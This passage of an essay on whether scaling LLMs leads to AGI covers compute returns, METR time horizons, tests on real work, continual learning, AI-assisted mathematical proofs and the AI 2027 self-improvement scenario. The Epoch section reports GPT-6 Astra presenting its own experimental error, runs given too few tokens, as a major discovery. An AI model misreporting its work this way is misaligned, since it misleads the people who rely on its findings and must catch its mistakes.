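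The gains were also uneven. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did worse at several kinds of strict reasoning. It scored lower in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its few losses on another large collection of tasks included mathematical induction and logical arguments.

The voucher shop's bug shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct repair is 300 tokens long, and 299 of them are routine code that any decent model would predict. The remaining token determines whether the new expiry date is 28 or 29 February. If a better model gives the right token a probability of 95% instead of 40%, the average loss over the repair falls by less than 0.003. So a model can gain the ability to fix the bug while its loss hardly changes, and a much larger fall in loss could come entirely from predicting surnames better.

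The scaling law is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than people sometimes claim. It gives good reason to expect a larger pretrained model to predict text better, but researchers have to measure separately whether the model also improves at planning, good judgement or anything else that models lack.

### The price of reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, tried to estimate the returns on the two newer kinds of scaling. OpenAI had published charts showing how o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose with each. It had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could still read the scale because the axes were logarithmic.

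According to Ord, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. He found similar slopes for an Anthropic model and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, though for some combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3 was consistent with this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

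Ord then compared these returns with those from pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step with inference alone would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching the step with reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in training compute.

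Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, making it 5.5 times as large. Ord noted that xAI seemed to have reached equal spending with Grok 4 in July 2025. He calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5.

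Most of the remaining gains would then have to come from longer thinking, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Ord thinks this matters for more than profits, because an AI system that needs 100 times the compute for each task can't immediately run in millions of copies.

The main evidence against Ord's forecast is that progress hasn't slowed. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the length of software tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending. By November METR was reporting a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points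 a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

Even so, Ord's ratios may still be right. They describe how much one training method gains from more compute, and companies have also changed the method, improved the base models and made thinking cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If the price of a given result falls that fast, one that costs 100 times too much today will be affordable in under two years. Outsiders can't check the ratios for the newest models, because the companies usually keep the relevant training curves confidential.

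Other evidence supports Ord's more general worry that the new methods have a narrower effect than pretraining. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI progress for acceleration and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, and companies have deliberately trained models on them. The fourth measure, where it found no acceleration, was a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools.

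Ord's percentages can also mislead, because the same increase in compute can raise a model's score by very different amounts depending on where it starts. Suppose success follows an S-shaped curve as steep as the one he describes, so that every 100-fold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by 16. A model that solves 1.5% of a set of problems would rise to 20%, then 80%, then 98.5%. The middle step would add 60 percentage points, while the first and last would each add 18.5.

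### Time horizons

METR tries to express ability in units that people understand. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

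METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method it used before the update. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the same task to an AI agent, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, METR fits the curve

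ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *a* reflects the agent's general ability and *b* how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

On this curve, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and *b* = 0.7 would have a horizon of about two hours at 80% reliability and about five minutes at 99%. The relevant horizon depends on the job. A mathematician can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the tenth, but a payroll department needs to be right almost every time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

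The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code may finish a "two-hour task" in much less than two hours, so METR suggests thinking of it as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

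Several researchers have checked the statistics:

- Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks, 29% of which lacked valid human timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend.
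- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If METR recruited better people for its harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and outsiders don't have the data to check.
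- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of how uncertain a single figure can be. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its collection had few tasks long enough to test the model.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. The horizon was twelve hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to nearly 70 hours by November, but the figure on the new tasks was 27. Her original prediction now looks quite good, though the change of tasks makes the comparison shaky. The growth rate is more trustworthy than any particular number of hours.

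Even the speed applies mainly to software tasks with clear answers. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the quality of the whole result. The November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

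The largest gap is between an estimate of the best model's horizon and companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability with data from OpenAI and Google, which imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Naam's comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. Employees may also give an AI impossible or badly explained tasks, some of which a person would fail too. The gap is much smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. So agents inside OpenAI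 are improving fast, but they fail at many short tasks that a benchmark would suggest they can do.

### Results on ordinary work

Epoch AI tested models on the work its own employees do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff mark each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

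That doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone, because Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major discovery about the models. Someone has to notice a mistake like that, which can take as much skill as doing the experiment.

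A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal benchmark scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons: benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the tests. On Epoch's tasks, models did better at coding and data analysis than at learning a house style from examples or deciding what to leave out of a chart. These results are limited because the tasks cover only a few kinds of work at one small organisation and the graders judge by their own taste.

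A larger test shows the same combination of low scores and fast improvement. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an AI's work on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web design, is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer agents also had better scaffolding, so not all of the gain comes from the models. Still, the success rate rose sixfold on work that companies can't easily write a program to check, which is some of the better evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code.

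An employer also gains much less from an AI that scores 65% than from one that scores 100%, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Fable 5.1 usually makes basic charts correctly on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates it. If models become reliable enough to automate many tasks at around the same time, the economic effects could grow suddenly even though the models improved steadily.

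### Chips, power, data and money

These trends track ability over time, so they don't directly show how much compute contributed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which happens to match the current growth in time horizons. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, and the supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends more on the design of the newest chips, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but it expects that growth to slow as well.

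These rates turn the returns on scaling into waiting times.

| Improvement | Extra compute | Years at 2.5-fold a year (chips alone) | Years at tenfold a year (with better algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut reducible pretraining error by about 30% | 10 times | 2.5 | 1 |
| Raise a score from 20% to 80% by thinking longer | 100 times | 5 | 2 |
| Raise it from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 10 | 4 |
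| Match one GPT generation by reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | 15 | 6 |

The figures are crude, since one company can buy a larger share of the world's chips, and algorithms won't improve equally fast for all three methods. But they show why people can disagree about whether scaling is nearly exhausted. Someone who counts only chips should expect long waits between large gains, while someone who also counts better algorithms should expect a large gain every year or two.

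Power is already a constraint. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at 946 megawatts. A hundred data centres of that size running constantly would use about 830 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the roughly 1,000 that the International Energy Agency projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. More efficient chips will help, but the agency also reports delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

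The supply of text is finite too. If the largest training runs of 2026 each used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, as extrapolated earlier, and spent them all on pretraining, they would each need about 115 trillion tokens to follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice. A run ten times larger would need about 365 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, add video or have models write new material. Model-written material works best where a program can throw out wrong answers, so a shortage of text would push companies further towards tasks that are easy to check.

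More compute also has to be paid for. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Three more doublings would take Nvidia's revenue alone to about $3.7 trillion a year, or around 3% of the world's current output. Investors might accept spending on that scale if AI were earning enough, but they would need to see tasks pass Epoch's 100% mark rather than stop at 65%.

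If spending stopped growing, progress wouldn't stop at once. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, cheaper computation and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. If time horizons grew at the same rate, they would double about every 5.5 months instead of every 3.6. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

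### Scores that start near zero

All of this makes continued gains over the next few years very likely. It doesn't show whether the abilities that models still lack will develop the same way, because a trend line can only include abilities that models already have to some degree.

A model may score close to zero because it is at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where even a large increase in compute makes little visible difference, or because its training method doesn't produce the ability at all. The score looks the same in both cases. In March 2026 people could reasonably have taken the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that LLMs lacked something basic, but by December the best models were playing its games well.

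Lasting memory has so far not improved along with other abilities. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the total score about doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. More training is unlikely to change that as long as a model's parameters stay fixed after release. The average can keep rising for years while this gap remains. Whether the gap matters depends on how much a model can learn from notes and text alone.

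## Whether a trained model can go on to learn new concepts

A model that fixes an expiry-date bug in a voucher shop's code can leave itself a note about leap years, then load the note in a later session and avoid the same mistake. People disagree about how much a model can learn this way. Some researchers expect longer contexts and better notes to serve the same purpose as the lasting changes that experience makes in a person's brain. Byrnes thinks notes can remind a model of facts but can't give it concepts that its training left out.

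### Why the weights stay fixed

For decades, the main reason to keep a network's parameters, or weights, fixed after training was catastrophic interference, in which a network that learned a new task lost much of its ability at earlier ones. Networks could also lose plasticity, meaning that early training made later learning harder.

Both problems have shrunk as models have grown, according to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. LLM developers already depend on this, because they train models in stages, and a stage would be useless if the next one erased what the model had learned.

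The remaining obstacles are more practical. Updating a large model often, or separately for each customer, is expensive. Most conversations don't reliably show what the model did right, so training on all of them could teach bad habits as easily as good ones. Companies also test a model's safety before release, and those results are less informative if the model keeps changing. Still, LLMs don't require fixed weights, even though developers commonly choose them. The coding company Cursor, for example, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours, using data from its customers' sessions.

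Between updates, a model can learn only from the text in its context. That text changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes each token. These changes are enough for the model to pick up a new set of complaint codes from three examples. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that activations can imitate a few steps of the weight changes training would make.

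According to the essay, current models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes the next one easier. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and may then understand the old ones better.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes thinks most discussion of continual learning is about keeping track of information, and that building new knowledge is the harder problem. He imagines giving Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, a database of facts from 1,000 textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog finds a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is, and the entries that explain those words use other words he doesn't know. He would need years of study before he could use the database. Byrnes says LLMs rarely seem this helpless because pretraining has covered nearly everything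 people have written down.

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire this kind of learning by imitating a system that has it. His example is the deep Q network, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it played. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves as it gets better at Breakout, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The original program would keep improving for another 10 million moves, but Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to.

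To keep improving, the frozen transformer would have to use its activations to simulate a different network and millions of changes to that network's weights. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the deep Q network's code. Training a transformer searches only among settings of its weights, and Byrnes thinks none of them would come close to doing what that code does. Likewise, he thinks an LLM can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between.

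Some researchers have reported success at something similar, called algorithm distillation. They train a transformer on the histories of agents that are learning a game, and find that the frozen transformer also improves as it plays. Byrnes suspects that the transformer has just picked up good strategies from the later parts of those histories. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a boss in a video game may then beat it in five minutes, but only because they have learned about that boss. One commenter offered a graph as a counterexample but later agreed that it didn't show what it seemed to show.

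Byrnes proposed testing this by stopping the recording while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the student overtakes it. Another commenter had some success with a similar but much smaller experiment. A small network trained on 50-step records learned to copy a method for choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning up to step 100. But that method has to store only a few running totals, rather than the whole set of weights that a deep Q network has to store.

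Byrnes would count it as real continual learning if engineers put an LLM inside a program that collected new data and retrained the weights. But he would credit the retraining program for the learning, and he doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train themselves on those concepts.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, tables of numbers that can represent operations such as rotating or stretching a shape. Byrnes imagines training an LLM on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks into the model's context. Could the model answer hard questions that the textbooks don't cover, and develop the subject further?

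Byrnes firmly predicts that a trained model couldn't learn a field of mathematics new to it from books supplied by a user, even if the user added the notes of the mathematicians who invented the field. A person would learn the field from the same books in weeks or months.

The concepts are difficult to learn because they depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) changes the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. To follow this example, a reader has to know what matrices and vectors are, and then how a matrix multiplies a vector.

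Byrnes expects the model to fail because a transformer has limited serial depth, the number of steps it can take one after another:

1. A transformer processes text in layers, perhaps a hundred of them in a large model. The first layer starts from the tokens themselves, and each later layer works on what the layers below have produced.
2. Information moves only upwards. While processing the 72nd token, layer 4 can use what layer 3 made of the 12th token, but not what layer 7 made of it.
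3. If the weights don't contain a concept, some layer has to work it out from the textbook. Only the layers above can then use it to work out the next concept.
4. A tall stack of new concepts can therefore use up all the layers before the model reaches the concept it needs.
5. The model then writes one token and starts again at layer 1 with the same weights, so it has to make sense of the textbook and its own notes afresh.

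The last step holds even though a model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. Each layer can use only the stored results of the layers below it, so the cache saves computation without adding depth. If a model had 100 layers and needed 10 of them for each new concept, it could stack ten concepts in one pass, though nobody knows the true number of layers per concept. A concept already in the weights needs far fewer layers, because a layer near the bottom can supply the meaning of "matrix" as soon as the word appears.

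### What notes can carry from one pass to the next

One commenter replied that writing removes the depth limit. The model chooses each token at the top layer and feeds it back in at the bottom, so later passes can build on the conclusions of earlier ones. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to a million layers in sequence. Reasoning models get much of their ability this way. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the activations for one token at one layer consist of thousands of numbers, but the model can pass on more information by writing more tokens.

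Byrnes answers that the notes would help the model no more than the textbook does. The textbook already explains that a matrix represents a transformation, and if the model can't understand that in one pass, it won't understand the same explanation in its own notes. He even says that no possible text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

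That claim is probably too strong. The commenter suggested that RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several versions, and notice when one isn't helping. An explanation such as "a direction that the operation stretches but doesn't turn" uses only everyday words, so a model might get the rough idea within a few layers. It could then use that explanation instead of starting from the definition of a matrix each time.

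But a rough idea isn't enough to extend the subject, because the model would have to keep finding such shortcuts even when the tenth concept makes sense only in terms of the ninth. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that RL is an inefficient way to teach it, and ended the exchange slightly less confident.

Another participant asked what would happen if engineers changed the design so that the first layer could use the last layer's results from the previous token. A sceptic could object that the weights still wouldn't contain the new concepts. An optimist could reply that the weights need to contain only a rule for learning, while the activations hold what the model has learned. Brains may work similarly, since the rules by which synapses change can stay much the same while the synapses themselves change.

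Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion-number working memory could do this in principle. He doesn't believe that training would ever find such a rule, or that the network would run efficiently if it did. He may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the serial-depth argument doesn't establish.

The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would take much learning of this kind. Models already have the well-developed concepts of statistics, computer science and machine learning in their weights, and many improvements may need little else. Byrnes similarly says that a model doesn't need to learn anything new to do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, because it was trained on as much code as someone could read in 100 years of doing nothing else.

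Success at such tasks can't settle the argument, because the two sides make different predictions only about work that needs several new concepts, each building on the last, or at least something as unfamiliar as the training method that Epoch AI asked models to reinvent.

### Models trained only on old text

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a rough substitute. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. This text contained no computer programs, so they tested whether the model could learn the programming language Python from its context. They showed it some randomly chosen Python functions, asked it to write new ones, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem.

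They did the same with smaller models trained on old text, and with modern models of the same design trained on the web. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either very simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, though the edit was only one character.

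A smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any trouble, and Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, concludes that talkie can't, or not really. Sloan adds that the tests only scratch the surface. The result fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is weak support for it for several reasons:

- talkie is tiny by current standards. The next model that Levine and colleagues planned was only about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.
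- It saw example programs instead of a textbook, and nobody had trained it to reason at length.
- Machines had transcribed its training text badly. In controlled trials, models learned from such text only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions, or about 70% after some automatic cleaning.

The experiment will also be hard to repeat with a much better model. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to match the original ChatGPT but not to come close to the models of 2026. Researchers can't simply tell a modern model to ignore later knowledge, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions don't reliably work.

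Even models trained on old text can pick up later information. For example, talkie can produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the post-war division of Germany because some later documents got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how unlikely a model rates 2,344 historical events, but it doesn't test whether the model can learn later ideas. Removing a single subject from modern text, as Byrnes suggests, would allow a much stronger model. Linear algebra would be a difficult choice, though, because so much of science and computing depends on it.

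### Turning documents into weight updates

If a model needs new concepts in its weights, the direct solution is to put them there. Developers often do this with a LoRA, a small addition to the existing weights. For a table of weights *W*, the new table is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they hold about 65,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

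Finding good values for *A* and *B* normally takes a separate round of training for each document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a second network that reads a document and produces the values in one pass. They trained it so that the updated model, without the document, would answer questions as the original model does with the document in its context. The method worked almost perfectly at recalling a fact hidden in a long text, even when the text was more than four times as long as the model's context window.

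Later work has improved the method, but it still has limits. The system in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) answers questions about documents better than earlier ones of its type, but a model that can see the full text still does better. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to a model with 284 billion parameters, about 20 times larger than any it had been used on before. After the update, the model correctly predicted the next token of a new document, given the preceding words, 84.9% of the time, up from about 63%. At that rate, it would recite a 20-token sentence without a mistake only about 4% of the time, if errors were equally likely at every token.

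The documents were also at most 4,096 tokens long (about 3,000 words), so a textbook would need many updates. *Latent Merger* (2026) offers a way to combine several updates into one.

When a commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA against him, Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't real continual learning. Charakorn and colleagues' training method partly supports him, because it teaches the system to copy the output the model would produce with the document in its context. If the model can't understand linear algebra with a textbook in its context, a perfect copy won't understand it either.

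Repeated updates might get around this. If a system turned the first chapter into a weight update before it read the second, an early layer could supply the meaning of "matrix", leaving nearly all the other layers free for the next idea. If each chapter introduced only a few concepts, no single pass would need much depth. But this would work only if an update let the model use a concept, and the published results mostly show that an updated model can recall text or answer questions about it.

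Benchmarks don't yet test this adequately. The storage test on which GPT-5 scored zero measures whether a model retains new information, which is easier than building on it. Chollet's games are too short to require many concepts that build on one another. A commenter under *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a paper that sorts continual learning into three levels (in context, through stored memories and through weight changes) and discusses how evaluation has to change. A good test of Byrnes's claim would give a system months of work in an unfamiliar field, then set it new problems that depend on the last concepts it encountered. Researchers could compare its score with that of a copy whose weights had stayed frozen.

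### Known tools in the Riemann proof

Before autumn 2026, Byrnes could say that mathematicians broadly agreed that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive challenge to that claim so far, but on present evidence it mostly combines known tools in a new and extraordinary way.

The proof grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions to certain equations. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. So if there are *N* solutions and each is a zero *m* times, then

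*N* ≤ *d*/*m*

and more repeats give a tighter limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody had a good equivalent of this for whole numbers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got past this. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy problem, one of them "already new and shocking", and guided Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. The solution uses theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of a repeated zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

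The other main tools were familiar too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations and bounds of a type from Iwasawa theory, both established parts of number theory. Rubinstein's guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a census of the published results the proof uses. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, only six weeks before the proof was complete.

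However, it is too early to say that the proof contains no new concept, because nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove in ordinary mathematical language, although the computer-checked version is complete. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but also leaves out the proof of a key bound. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its right proof. Mathematicians may not discover that a chain of lifts deserves to be its own concept until they look for the right proof.

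The history of Stepanov's theorem also shows how hard it is to tell from a theorem which concepts its proof will need. André Weil had proved the same kind of result in the 1940s, and he helped rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Stepanov needed little more than polynomials. Someone who had seen only Weil's proof could easily have concluded that the theorem required new foundations. Forecasters may have made a similar mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. A week before the announcement, they expected it to remain open until 2035.

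Commentators disagree about how much credit Claude should get. Marcus (2026) says in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have done it without Alpöge's guidance, and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the result. He is right that a human chose the direction, but Claude suggested the length of the chain. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but an idea can be new before anyone understands it.

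*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that astonished experts. AlphaGo had learned to value such moves during training, and its weights were fixed by the time of the match. A model with frozen weights can still produce something nobody has seen before, so a surprising result isn't evidence that it has learned anything since training.

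### The invariant subspace counterexample

In December 2026 an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space (a Hilbert space) has to leave some smaller subspace in place. Claude found an operation that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the operation as a stack of small shifting blocks, and three separate proof checkers accepted the argument.

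Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, so the question and the general strategy were familiar. Specialists will have to judge whether the construction contains a new idea. This should be easier than with the Riemann proof, since the paper is only five pages long.

Neither result is a version of the linear algebra experiment, because Claude's training had covered the fields it drew on. But the Riemann proof provides some relevant evidence. It consists of 175,187 files of code, and later files rely on definitions and intermediate results that weren't in any training data. An AI system can evidently build on a lot of new material that isn't already in its weights. Byrnes could reply that each new definition is only a step or two beyond concepts Claude already had, and that a proof checker caught Claude's mistakes along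 the way.

Byrnes expected models without real continual learning to fall back on familiar concepts when the work became innovative enough. Even if he is right, this limit matters less than it seemed to in March. Familiar concepts were enough to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, so a model that never learned a new one could still do a large share of research.

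## Whether AI systems can find a missing breakthrough themselves

AI companies can use that research ability to study AI, so many forecasters think whether LLMs can become AGI matters less than it seems. Even if Byrnes is right that AGI needs a learning method LLMs lack, LLM agents may soon do enough AI research to discover it. AGI would then arrive only a little later than if LLMs could become AGI themselves.

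The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists the assumptions behind the expectation that AI will soon automate much of AI research. One is that a great deal of the work, such as optimising software and testing experiments, is software engineering. This is probably true of most work at an AI company, but the argument works only if it is also true of the work that would find the missing method, which is harder to believe. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

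### The route in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known version of the argument. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain:

1. In 2026, OpenBrain uses LLM agents mostly to write code, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.
2. In January 2027, a new agent that never stops training triples the pace.
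3. By March, thousands of copies of that agent have helped to make two breakthroughs. One lets a model feed its activations back into its own early layers, so it no longer has to write down everything it wants to remember. The other is a better way to train a model on the results of its own long efforts.
4. The next model codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments need chips and extra coding helps less and less.
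5. By September, the copies have made AI learn much more efficiently, though still far less efficiently than a brain. Their successor is a better AI researcher than anyone alive, and its copies make a year's progress in a week.

The first breakthrough is much the same design change that came up in the argument with Byrnes about serial depth. So the scenario only requires today's LLMs to be good enough at research to find a better design for AGI, even if their own design isn't the right one.

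The fourth step shows why a huge workforce of coders isn't enough. If chips limit how many experiments can be run, progress depends on choosing the right ones. *TastyBench*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a forecast from *AI 2027* that without better choices, research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

So far, the early steps look realistic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz calls this several months ahead of the scenario. But the missing-breakthrough argument depends on the third step,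 and faster progress with existing methods is only indirect evidence about that step.

### Two objections

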